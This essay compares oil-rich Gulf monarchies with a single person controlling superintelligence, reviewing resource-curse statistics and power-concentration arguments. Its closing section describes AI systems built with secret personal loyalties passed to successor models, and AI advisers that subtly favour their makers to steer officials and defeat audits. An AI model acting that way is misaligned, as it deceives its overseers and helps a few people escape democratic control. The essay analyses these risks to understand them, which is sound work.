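The correction is much larger for a country that oil has made much richer. If income per person rises twentyfold and oil exports end up at 45 percent of GDP, about Kuwait's level in Ross's data, the same formula gives a net gain of 1.2 points (−1.56 + 2.76). This shows that even the direction of the estimated effect can depend on the comparison. It is not evidence that oil made Kuwait more democratic, because the formula describes an average across very different countries. When Herb compared oil states with the poorer countries they would probably have been without oil, he found no consistent net harm to democracy.

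His correction has its own weakness, because nobody knows how poor those countries would have been without oil. Kuwait had a busy port and a pearling fleet before it had oil, and might have found another way to grow. The transition rates that Andersen and Ross report do not have this problem, because they are simple counts, not adjusted for income.

Oil's share of the economy is also a misleading measure, because it is high wherever people earn little from anything else. In Ross's figures for 1995, Yemen, one of the poorest Arab countries, relies on oil more than Saudi Arabia does. Many later researchers have switched to oil income per person, which better indicates how much a ruler can give each citizen.

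### Institutions that came before the oil

Norway suggests that oil does less harm where voters already control the government. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik tested a related idea in 2006, although they studied economic growth, not democracy. They let the effect of resources depend on the quality of a country's institutions and, as Herb reports, found that resources slowed growth only where institutions were weak. They rated institutions from 0 to 1 for such things as the rule of law and corruption. In their main estimate, the effect of resources on growth is proportional to

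−14.3 + 15.4 × (quality of institutions)

The harm disappears once institutional quality reaches about 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries in the sample were above that level, so by this estimate a country needs some of the best institutions in the world to avoid the harm. However, the ratings date from the 1980s, by which time many of the countries had been exporting resources for decades. Some may have had good institutions because they had managed the money well, rather than the other way round.

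In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) found that resource windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made autocracies more autocratic. The effect was strong in moderately entrenched autocracies and almost nil in deeply entrenched ones. The result for democracies fits Norway. The result for deeply entrenched autocracies suggests that another oil boom would change little in Saudi Arabia, where no elected institution can restrain the king.

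Other researchers have built an artificial comparison for each country by combining similar countries that had no oil boom. In 2019, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti used this method to study oil discoveries and found that the effect on democracy varied from country to country. Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave applied it to seven countries that became reliant on oil after the price rise of 1973. According to Herb, Algeria behaved as rentier theory predicts, but Ecuador and Nigeria did not clearly do so. This method suits the question better than a worldwide average because it estimates the effect separately for each country, but its reliability depends on which countries are combined to make the comparison.

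### Is the curse mainly Arabian?

Several later studies have found no general curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used three measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person.

Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that between 1960 and 2007 oil exporters tended to become more democratic after world prices rose. Each extra percentage point of growth from a price rise raised a country's score on Polity, a standard democracy index, by about 0.2 percent of the index's full range at first and about 2 percent in the long run. Few exporters can influence the world price, so their politics probably did not cause the price rises. But the result covers only what happens when an exporter earns more from its oil, and the exporter might still have been more democratic if it had never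 had oil.

The most far-reaching reassessment, Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argues that if oil prevents democracy, it does so overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled or slipped back, while producers in Southeast Asia split between democracies and lasting dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia, both long-standing dictatorships with a great deal of oil, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner suspect that in some regions oil even helped new democracies survive. They attribute the differences to each dictatorship's institutions and the groups whose support it relied on, which oil did not entirely determine.

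Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf monarchies introduce survivorship bias into the statistics, because researchers can study only the states that lasted. Britain once protected more than a dozen small sultanates and sheikhdoms in what is now southern Yemen. They had no oil industry, and revolutionaries overthrew them in 1967, so no dataset today includes them as separate countries. Without oil, Qatar might also have disappeared, as might Bahrain, which Iran claimed until 1970. On this view, oil may have preserved small monarchies as independent states, rather than preventing them from becoming democracies. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no evidence that oil harms democracy.

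This is a good reason not to treat Qatar, Bahrain and the Emirates as separate evidence for a worldwide law. But Bahrainis would still not live in a democracy if Saudi Arabia or Iran had absorbed Bahrain, even though researchers would count one fewer autocracy.

### What statistics can establish about the Gulf

Except for Kuwait, the Gulf monarchies have hardly become more or less democratic over time, so comparing each one with its own past reveals little. Comparing them with other countries is also difficult, because they differ from most of the world not only in their oil but also in their hereditary rulers, small citizen populations and history of foreign protection. When Ross allowed for a separate effect of being on the Arabian Peninsula, his estimated effect of oil fell by 60 percent. It was still statistically significant, but being on the peninsula and relying on oil were so closely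 correlated in his data that he could not reliably separate their effects.

The six monarchies also affect one another. Saudi and Emirati forces helped Bahrain's king stay in power in 2011, and the other Gulf rulers approved when Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024. The six therefore provide more evidence than a single case but less than six independent ones, and a standard analysis that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in its results.

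More data of the same kind would not help much. Herb says statistical methods might work better if there were a few thousand countries as oil-rich as Kuwait, but there are only three or four. He also doubts that an average effect would be very useful, since oil seems to work differently at $300 per person than at $30,000. A doctor can prescribe penicillin without knowing how it works because it affects most patients in much the same way, but oil's effects vary between countries. It has helped pay for a democracy in Venezuela and for a presidential guard in the Republic of Congo.

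The statistics support the claim that, since about 1980, dictatorships with oil have been less likely to become democracies than those without it. The evidence is too weak to establish that Kuwait or Qatar would be democratic today without oil, or whether benefits or police did more to keep people there quiet. Eibl and Hertog's finding that organised threats lead oil rulers to spend more depends less on the Gulf, because it held when they left out the Middle East.

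Close comparisons between similar countries can answer some questions that worldwide averages cannot. Herb compares Kuwait with the Emirates, which have very different economies despite similar oil wealth, so oil alone cannot explain the difference. Kuwait's elected members of parliament were defending state jobs and had little reason to encourage private businesses that would mostly employ foreigners and pay little tax. In the Emirates, the ruling families and other large investors set policy. They let in huge numbers of low-paid workers and favoured development that raised the value of their own investments, especially in property.

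If Herb is right, Kuwait's economy should have started to look more like that of the Emirates after the emir suspended parliament. It was still stagnant a year later, but that was probably too soon to judge, and the war of 2026 has made later comparisons much harder.

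## What rentier rule predicts for one person who controls superintelligence

Even the richest oil ruler needs officers who obey him, engineers who run the wells and foreigners who buy the oil. Most rulers who shared their wealth widely had also faced a movement that might have overthrown them. Someone with sole control of a superintelligence might not need or fear anyone. Most writers who compare AI with oil consider a less extreme case, in which many governments and companies own AI that does people's jobs, so their argument has to change before it applies to one person.

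### The intelligence curse, step by step

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the motives of "powerful actors", by which they mean states, companies and other large organisations. The argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful actors invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can vote them out or overthrow them.
2. Once AI does every job better and more cheaply, people stop bringing in money. A school, for example, no longer produces taxable workers.
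3. Governments live off taxes on AI companies instead, much as oil states live off oil. In 2022 all corporate taxes together supplied only 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue.
4. AI also replaces people in the army and the bureaucracy, so the public can no longer threaten those in charge.
5. Powerful actors then stop investing in people, who cannot earn a living and have to rely on charity.

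Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but they think incentives shape societies in the long run. They take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they held power. Iron could arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

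The first step is open to dispute. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that this view may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is worth little, especially the elderly. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners. The United States has been less dependable towards children, who cannot vote. Congress expanded the child tax credit in 2021 and then let the expansion lapse, and within a year child poverty rose from 5.2 to 12.4 percent on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure. Electoral pressure may therefore explain transfers to people who don't work better than kindness does.

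The evidence from resource-rich countries is weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. Their main example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is very poor and has untapped minerals worth $24 trillion. But minerals still in the ground yield no rent, and by Drago and Laine's own figure, mining supplies only about a third of the state's revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is more careless and falsely states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Oman's child mortality is a small fraction of Equatorial Guinea's, and Saudi citizens each receive thousands of dollars a year in oil money.

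Gulf citizens pay little tax and still get schools, clinics and salaries, so a government that doesn't need productive people may invest in them anyway. Fear of revolt explains much of this spending. Since no Gulf ruler has been entirely free of that fear, their generosity is poor evidence of how a ruler without it would treat citizens.

### Relying on the threat of revolt

Eibl and Hertog find that organised threats lead oil rulers to spend more. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine consider whether such threats could have the same effect on someone who controls superintelligence, and raise three objections.

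A ruler who gives in to a threat still has no reason of his own to invest in people, so the resource curse remains. Eibl and Hertog would probably agree, since they assume that rulers keep as much as they safely can.

Drago and Laine also expect the concessions to be unstable, because a ruler who has calmed people with welfare can return to repression. The record is mixed. Turkmenistan ended its free gas when a new president decided he could no longer afford it, but Oman's services have outlasted the rebels by nearly half a century. Oman's rulers may have kept the services because they feared provoking new opponents, a fear that a sole controller of superintelligence would not have.

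The remaining objection, which matters most for a sole controller, is that AI would give a state far more "infrastructural power", the capacity to see and act throughout its territory, so it could spot nearly every serious threat. Cheap autonomous drones could also make armed uprisings hopeless. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, and that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will suffer from it.

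### From many owners to one

Drago and Laine do not expect one actor to take over the world, because they think AI will advance gradually enough for several actors to keep up. They also oppose it as a goal. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that "there is no recourse" if the person in charge or a successor turns out to be corrupt.

Their argument changes in two ways if one person controls everything. First, competing owners have a reason to be stingy, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't. A sole controller has no rival and so lacks this reason. Second, competing owners can hold one another to a promise, whereas nobody could punish a sole controller for breaking one. Trammell and Ho observe that rich people pay tax partly because other rich people's taxes fund the courts that punish cheats, and that similar arrangements could sustain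 transfers to people without work.

The table applies each explanation of rulers' generosity to someone in that position.

| Why rulers share | What it implies for a sole controller |
|---|---|
| Benefits keep the population quiet (rentier bargain) | No reason to share, since an angry population could not hurt him |
| The ruler must pay his winning coalition | No reason to pay anyone, including generals and relatives |
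| Welfare wins over people who might join a centre-seeking movement | Welfare ends once no movement could succeed |
| People produce revenue and can remove the ruler (intelligence curse) | No reason to invest in them |
| Voters already control the money (Norway) | Does not apply, since nobody can overrule him |
| The ruler wants people to live well | Welfare continues for as long as he wants it to |

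Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's budget condition shows what happens to the theories based on self-interest. If citizens' work yields no tax and the coalition has no members, the condition shrinks to

R ≥ p·g

The controller can spend as much or as little of his wealth on public goods as he likes without endangering his position. Under the theory, he has no reason to share, and he has a reason to refuse only if he wants everything for himself.

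In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which elites no longer depend on workers and soldiers. They would then have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. At the extreme, they might see no reason for most people to exist. Carvalho calls this a tail risk and considers the treatment of colonised peoples its closest precedent.

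Carvalho also mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who are closer to the rentier case. Conscripts with rifles made them unnecessary, and in 1876 the government forced them to exchange their hereditary stipends for bonds. Many rebelled the following year and lost. This supports the view that people lose their privileges when they lose their usefulness. But the stipends had taken a large share of the government's revenue. A controller who could support everyone with a tiny share of revenue would have much less reason to stop.

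### How far a little goodwill would go

Some rulers have more goodwill toward their people than others. Neither Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi nor Obiang of Equatorial Guinea faced a mass movement at home, yet Zayed spent freely on his people and Obiang mostly did not. The earlier example of a ruler with 100 units of rent left out goodwill by assuming he cared only about what he could keep.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's character. Suppose a controller has T units to divide and gives citizens y of them. He chooses y to maximise

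ln(T − y) + a·ln(y)

The first term is his satisfaction with his own share, and the second is his satisfaction with the citizens' share, weighted by a. The logarithms mean that every doubling of a share adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra unit matters less the more there is already. He stops giving when one more unit would cost him as much satisfaction as it brought:

1/(T − y) = a/y, so y = T·a/(1 + a)

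| Weight on citizens (a) | Citizens' share | Out of 100 units | Out of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | about 1 | about 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If 100 units stands for everything the world produces today, a million units is an economy 10,000 times as large. Even a controller with a weight of 0.0001 would hand over about as much as the whole world now produces. A controller with a weight of zero would hand over nothing, however rich he became.

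In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine calculated that if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, giving 1 percent of it to foreigners could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that 0.00001 percent of GDP might be enough to pay every human $40,000 a year. This would require an economy nearly 30 million times as large as today's.

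The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Open Thread 415* that after 100-fold growth, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people as well off as they are now. He expects this to happen, since Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Only the charitable 2 percent is relevant to a sole controller, because government redistribution depends on voters and courts. In an earlier post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander assured readers they would be fine even under an oligarchy, and cited a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give away 10 percent of his wealth. One person's pledge is weak evidence about whoever might end up in control. Alexander later clarified that oligarchy is a serious danger, though more to freedom and democracy than to living standards.

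All these sums depend on how quickly a rich person's own wants fade. Suppose they never do, so that each extra unit is worth as much to the controller as the last. He then maximises

(T − y) + b·ln(y)

where b is the weight he puts on citizens. The answer is y = b, so citizens get the same number of units whether the total is 100 or a million. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* argues that selfish wants do become satisfied as people get rich. Drago and Laine think that greed has no natural stopping point. They could both be right about different wants. Nobody can enjoy a million dinners a day, but someone who wanted to settle other galaxies could always use more.

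The logarithmic formula also assumes some generosity. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a controller who places any positive weight on citizens would always give them something, whereas real people are evidently able to leave others with nothing. The formula treats citizens as a single recipient, so it yields the same total whether he divides the money among everyone or, like Qatar, gives most of it to 12 percent of residents. A cruel controller might place a negative weight on citizens and would then spend resources on making them worse off.

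### Why power stays expensive

Abundance reduces what the controller loses by giving away goods, but not what he loses by granting others a veto. Suppose an elected assembly could block anything he wanted to do, and would block one decision in ten. He would lose a tenth of his decisions whether he had 100 units of wealth or a million, and with a million, each decision would affect far more. If he gave away 9,900 of his million units, he would keep 99 percent of a fortune he could hardly use up.

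A controller who puts a weight of 0.01 on citizens could therefore make everyone rich and never hold an election, so his generosity would be weak evidence that he meant to share control later. This fits Daoud's remark that governments find it easier to give up money than power.

The controller might let people decide matters he didn't care about, such as what their children learn or how their towns look. Many people would value that more than an extra share of the wealth. But he could take that power back, as Kuwait's emirs took back their parliament's powers three times. To give an assembly a lasting veto, he would have to make the superintelligence refuse his orders whenever the assembly objected, and he would then no longer be its sole controller.

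Some people would accept that loss. A controller might distrust his own judgment or his eventual successor, or believe that people ought to govern themselves. Bhutan, a kingdom that earns much of its revenue by selling hydropower to India, is an encouraging example. Its fourth king pressed for an elected parliament even though many of his subjects were content without one. The 2008 constitution lets parliament force a king to abdicate if a referendum approves. The fourth king may have acted partly to avoid trouble, since Nepal's monarchy was collapsing nearby. Still, he gave up power he could probably have kept for years, and theories of rentier rule don't explain why.

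### Whether ownership would protect people

If a controller's payments are insecure, citizens might be safer owning the machines that produce the wealth. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control each gives people over capital (income-producing assets such as company shares or robots). The first two columns of the table follow their ranking, and the last applies it to a sole controller.

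| Arrangement | What citizens control | How a sole controller could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Votes for lawmakers who can tax and regulate firms | Ignore the lawmakers |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Votes for a government that also owns shares | Take over the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and shareholder votes | Stop enforcing their ownership |
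| Capital with kill switches | Devices that direct, shut down or destroy particular machines | Disable the devices or build other machines |

Trammell and Ho's ranking makes sense in a country with working courts. A shareholder can collect dividends even if the firm moves abroad, while a person on a basic income depends on a government that may lose the firm's taxes. If one person controls the whole world, the firm cannot move outside his control, and the courts enforce what he tells them to.

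Some oil states have already treated property this way. In 2017 the Saudi government held some of the country's biggest owners of capital in the Ritz-Carlton, and their shares and land gave them no means of resisting. In Kuwait, some people who lost their citizenship also lost access to their bank accounts.

*Dos Capital* collects similar doubts about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, observes that property rights have not been robust to changes this large in the past. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asserting legal ownership against a superintelligence to writing a claim in crayon and waving it at the sea. He is describing an AI that disregards human law, whereas an obedient superintelligence would respect property only as far as its controller wanted.

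Kill switches come closest to real protection. Trammell and Ho compare them to a strike, because people could switch off machines much as workers withhold labour. They use the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and warn that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. A switch that the controller could not disable would give people a veto, so he would have the same reason to refuse it as to refuse an assembly.

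Ownership could help more before anyone has sole control. If millions of people hold capital, and some of it comes with real control over machines, it is harder for one person to gather enough to dominate the rest. Trammell and Ho similarly suggest that spreading capital could benefit everyone, not just its owners. But people can sell what they own, as Kuwaitis did when the state allotted them shares in new companies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which people receive tradable claims on resources in space, because the wealthy could buy up the claims and gain control. A ban on sales would prevent this if someone could enforce it.

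### Kuwait as a picture of life without work

Writers also use the Gulf to imagine how people would live if machines did all the work. Bryn Barnard's essay *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* (2026) treats migrant workers as robots and citizens' state salaries as a basic income. Barnard, an artist who taught at an international school in Kuwait for five years, thinks the arrangement has left many Kuwaitis without skills. Some of his pupils could not tie their shoes because maids had always done it for them. Others paid workshops to build their school models. He also describes a state employee who drew a salary for more than a decade without turning up.

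Most of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from an unusual group. Families who pay for an international school are richer than most Kuwaitis, and having a maid may keep a child from learning to tie his shoes in any country. Barnard has some broader evidence, such as Kuwait's low scores in international school tests, but poor schools could explain those scores as easily as guaranteed incomes. He also gives counterexamples, including the country's successful television industry and a film-maker who used a state scholarship to start a career in Hollywood.

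Some of Barnard's facts need correcting. He counts three migrants for every Kuwaiti, while the population figures imply about two. He describes Kuwait as a democracy with frequent elections, although the emir had suspended parliament in 2024. In Fair Observer's *FO Talks*, he puts citizens' benefits at $33,000 to $60,000 a year, but his essay gives almost the same range for GDP per head, which is a different measure.

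Kuwait is also a poor test of life without work, because most employed Kuwaitis have government jobs. They receive money for holding a post and may lose that money if they take up something more useful. A basic income would not have that condition. Researchers can learn more from Kuwait about undemanding jobs than about free time, and even for that they would need to compare Kuwaitis with similar people elsewhere.

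Barnard also warns that a state that promises lifelong security may try to reduce the number of people entitled to it. This warning is better supported, since Kuwait has revoked citizenship on a huge scale, though only partly to save money.

Consultants have begun to discuss whether Gulf governments could pay citizens an income from AI. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI dividend* quotes an estimate of $4.8 trillion for the region's sovereign wealth funds. Several governments also own AI companies directly, so they might not need to tax private firms to fund the payments. The article mostly reports experts' opinions and cites no government that plans such a payment. Tony Hallside, who runs an investment firm, expects any Gulf version to start with citizens. Asma Derja of the Ethical AI Alliance objects that much AI wealth exists only as high share prices, and that "someone with power has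 to choose to redirect that revenue".

The sums are modest for now. If the funds each year paid out 3 percent of their $4.8 trillion, as Norway's rule allows, the six states' roughly 27 million citizens would receive about $5,300 each. Including all 61 million residents would reduce the payment to about $2,400.

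## Where the comparison with oil rulers fails

A Gulf government that paid its citizens an income from AI would still need officials to run the scheme, soldiers to guard the state and foreigners to buy its exports. Someone with sole control of a superintelligence might need none of them. He might also rule for much longer than any sheikh and know far more about his subjects. Nearly all of these differences would make him less likely to share power, though some would make him more likely to share goods.

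### Workers, soldiers and officials

Even dictators depend on other people to fight, administer and produce for them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, treats this dependence as a check on every ruler so far. Gulf rulers needed fewer workers, since oil fields employ few people, but they still needed soldiers. Oman's welfare state followed a coup in which soldiers chased the sultan through his palace. Nobody could organise a coup like that against a ruler whose guards were machines that obeyed only him. Forethought adds that such a ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him to power.

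Machines might also be cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once they are mass-produced. At $1 an hour, 100,000 robots working round the clock would cost about $880 million a year, a little over 1 percent of what Saudi Arabia spent on its military in 2025. Today's robots can't do a soldier's job, so this is only a guide to what a ruler might pay for ones that could.

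Without this dependence, a ruler is less likely to share goods or power, because he does not need to buy loyalty with stipends, police jobs or seats on a council. He can also carry out plans that most people would refuse to help with, as Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought report, argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone running a project of that size has to persuade the staff that it is at least acceptable.

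Hadshar also mentions a more hopeful argument, which she doesn't find very convincing, that a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational motive to censor people or torture dissidents. In the earlier example, the ruler would keep all 100 units of rent by doing nothing, compared with 70 if he shared and 80 if he paid for repression. But spite and fanaticism could still make him cruel, and his safety might depend on surveillance that he could never switch off.

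The change would take time, and people might gain influence before they lost it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual work could become more valuable for a while if AI took over office work before robots could replace the people doing it by hand. Workers could use that period to demand stronger institutions as well as higher pay.

### Foreign customers and protectors

Oil is worth little to a ruler who cannot sell it abroad. Turkmenistan stopped providing free gas after losing most of its foreign customers, and Qatar's oil and gas income fell by three-quarters when the 2026 war disrupted its exports. Foreign governments have also influenced how oil rulers treat their people. Britain helped install the Omani sultan who built schools, and Saudi and Emirati forces helped Bahrain's king resist his citizens.

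A person who controlled the whole world would have no foreign customers to lose or foreign patron to please. He would also have no rivals to conquer or outcompete him. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries that ran things differently.

A ruler with the only superintelligence would have no foreign enemies. No war or blockade could interrupt the income that pays for his citizens' benefits, but no foreign government could push him to pay them either. He would also have less reason to share power. Kuwait's emirs were most willing to respect their constitution when they needed Kuwaitis' support against Iraq, and a ruler without enemies would never need that kind of support. If several states had superintelligence, their rulers would be more like oil rulers.

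### A resource that grows

Oil rulers have to plan for low prices and for the day the oil runs out. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances twice after the price collapsed. The output of a superintelligence could keep growing for a long time, so existing benefits would take up a shrinking share of it. In 2025 about 42 percent of Saudi oil money reached citizens in traceable forms. If total oil money doubled ten times and citizens still received the same amount, their share would be about 0.04 percent. Someone who controlled a superintelligence and had even slight goodwill would therefore be more likely to share goods than an oil ruler with the same goodwill.

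Oil rulers have an economic reason to invest in their people because their oil may run out, a reason that a controller with an inexhaustible income would not have. Saudi Arabia let women drive in 2018, during a campaign to make its economy less dependent on oil, and many more women have since taken jobs.

Growth also makes a ruler less likely to share power, because a shortage is one of the few times he needs his people's cooperation. Jordan's government faced more pressure for representation in the 1980s, when foreign aid fell. Even then, a ruler may grant other freedoms and still deny people a say in politics. Weeks before Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on women driving, the authorities arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it.

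### Whether AI produces rent at all

Some critics of the intelligence curse argue that AI is a poor match for oil because its owners cannot simply collect the income. Oil in the ground doesn't become obsolete when a neighbour finds a better field, but an AI model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, so its owner has to keep spending on the next model.

*Unit economics vs the singularity* explains why competition could be fierce. Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, to get similar performance at lower cost. Prices then fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to run a model, and a company can stay ahead only through constant progress. Suppose an answer that costs $2 to compute sells for $10, leaving the model's owner $8 that looks like rent. If a rival starts selling a nearly identical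 answer for $3, the owner has to match that price and makes only $1, and may need to spend all of it on research to earn anything next year.

This is a good objection to comparing competing AI companies to oil sheikhs. But whoever owns the chips, power stations and land that every company needs may collect the rent instead. Competition also doesn't help people who depend on the companies' owners for benefits, because money spent on the next model is unavailable for services such as clinics.

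The objection is much weaker if one person controls the only superintelligence. He has no competitor to undercut him, he controls the computers as well as the model, and he doesn't need to sell anything. He might still have to spend something on security to stop new rivals from appearing, but he wouldn't have to race anyone to improve a product.

A world ruler's income would not be rent as Beblawi and Daoud define it, because he would have no outside world to earn it from. But machines would do the productive work, so he could live off domestic income without depending on the people around him, and that independence is what made oil rulers unaccountable.

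### Leaving

When Kuwait's pearl merchants left for Bahrain in 1910, their protest worked because the ruler needed their money and they had somewhere to go. Gulf rulers today would lose little revenue if citizens left, although they would quickly notice if the migrants who do most of the labor did.

A controller who didn't need anyone's work would lose nothing if people left, and if he ruled the whole world they would have nowhere to go. He would be less likely to share either goods or power, since he wouldn't have to offer people better terms to keep them. Critics would also lose the protection of exile. A Saudi satirist with asylum in Britain could sue the Saudi government in London and win, but under a world government one ruler would control the courts in both countries.

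People might eventually be able to leave for space, and a controller with a whole galaxy could let them settle part of it while giving up little. But settlers beyond his reach could build their own superintelligence. To remain in sole control, he would have to stop them from leaving or send machines to watch them.

### Death and succession

Turkmenistan's free gas ended under a new president, although his predecessor had promised to keep it. A ruler's death or a quarrel in his family can also give other people influence. Kuwait's parliament helped settle a succession in 2006, and Saudi public employees may have got their allowances back in 2017 because the king wanted a smooth change of heir.

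AI could remove the openings for political change that a ruler's death and family rivalries create. 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values after he died, and better medicine might keep him alive much longer. He would also not need to keep relatives loyal, so family rivalries would matter less.

If one ruler in five would choose to share power, a dynasty with five rulers over 125 years would have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one who did. With a single ruler who reigned for all 125 years and never changed his mind, the chance would be only 20 percent. The same arithmetic applies to rulers who would end everyone's benefits, so a permanent ruler also spares people the risk of a worse successor. A long reign therefore makes power-sharing less likely, but it could make the sharing of goods either more or less secure, depending on the ruler.

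AI might also let a ruler make a promise he cannot break, which no oil monarchy has managed. Hadshar suggests that AI systems could enforce agreements permanently, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible. A controller could then guarantee everyone a permanent income without giving them a say in anything else, but he would have to want to bind himself. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is more optimistic than most about one person controlling an artificial superintelligence (ASI), but doubts that someone with secure power would commit himself to a fixed path, because it would mean giving up freedom.

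### Advice

Herd attributes much of the suffering under dictators to ignorance rather than malice. One of his examples is the "Ryazan miracle", in which a Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later production. Oil rulers receive bad advice too. Qaboos complained that his father was cut off from the people of Oman, and a government research centre in Bahrain declined to run Gengler's survey in case the results displeased its superiors.

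A ruler could use a superintelligence to find out which villages lacked clean water and which officials had lied about it. This would help him distribute goods more successfully, if he wanted to help. But it would also remove a practical reason to share power, which is that elections and a free press help a government find out what is going wrong. Defenders of the Gulf monarchies already argue that rulers can learn what people want in other ways, and their argument would be much stronger if a machine could do this better than a parliament.

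The ruler might not want the truth. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it expects rulers to reject any AI that second-guesses them and demand one that agrees with them. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked to, and that the owner would remember having asked. But Herd admits that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions and may tell their AI not to raise them either. If so, the quality of advice depends on the ruler's character, as it does with human advisers.

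### Whether security makes rulers better

Herd and cousin_it published a debate in August 2026 on whether one or a few people should control powerful AI. Herd's main argument applies to every case of oil rule. He says that no past ruler was secure and many risked death or torture if they lost power, so their conduct is weak evidence of how someone with nothing to fear would behave. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that secure power would improve them over time by removing the pressure to compete. He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent. He still considers control by one person dangerous, but less so than giving many people AI that could build new weapons or more powerful AI.

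Cousin_it replies that unaccountable power has usually been bad for the people under it. Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime brutalised the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. Herd answers that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, whereas a controller would not need anything his subjects had. But a ruler who doesn't need people may not want them either, and cousin_it suggests that he could create new creatures he liked better. Readers of the debate also argued that comfort may make people complacent, since moral growth often comes from hardship, and nobody would expect a three-year-old whose every wish came true to grow up wise. They added that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape the culture to make everyone admire him. Herd accepts this concern, but expects a ruler who wants admiration to earn it by giving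 people what they want.

Herd is right that evidence from the Gulf cannot show how a perfectly safe ruler would behave. But his own optimism also has little evidence behind it, and he says that his guesses are unreliable. The partial evidence from the Gulf is discouraging. The Emirati rulers were among the most secure in the region when their courts sentenced dozens of people to life in prison over an advocacy group. One of the charges against Ahmed Mansoor was insulting the country's "status and prestige", which suggests that a ruler can punish critics out of pride as well as fear. Herd could reply that these rulers still had enemies at home and abroad, so nobody has yet observed a perfectly safe ruler.

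### Starting from a democracy

Several leading AI developers work in the United States, an established democracy, so its starting point looks more like Norway's than Saudi Arabia's. Hadshar finds Norway's example somewhat reassuring, but she told 80,000 Hours that Norway might have stayed democratic because it relies less on oil. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If that is the reason, Norway's example is not very reassuring, because she expects AI to supply almost all government revenue eventually.

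In any case, a sole controller must already have escaped the institutions that protected Norway. Hadshar's account of how this could happen combines three processes:

- **Seizing institutions.** A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally rather than the law. Or the head of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would do the same to the one after, until the company supplied the army.
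- **Outgrowing them.** A company or country with a large lead in AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined, at which point laws and regulators might no longer be able to restrain it.
- **Confusing the public.** Events could move too fast for people to follow, and they might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them.

She thinks the processes are most dangerous together. In a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that directs American AI development. Apex also supplies the systems that brief the other members. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

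This route to power would bypass Norway's safeguards without abolishing any of them. Parliament, auditors and the press can restrain the government only if they can work out what it is doing. An auditor who relies on a company's AI to examine that company's accounts may find nothing wrong. Voters could be content, too. Hadshar imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the largest handouts while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Citizens could still vote but, like those in the Gulf, would lack the leverage to defend their benefits.

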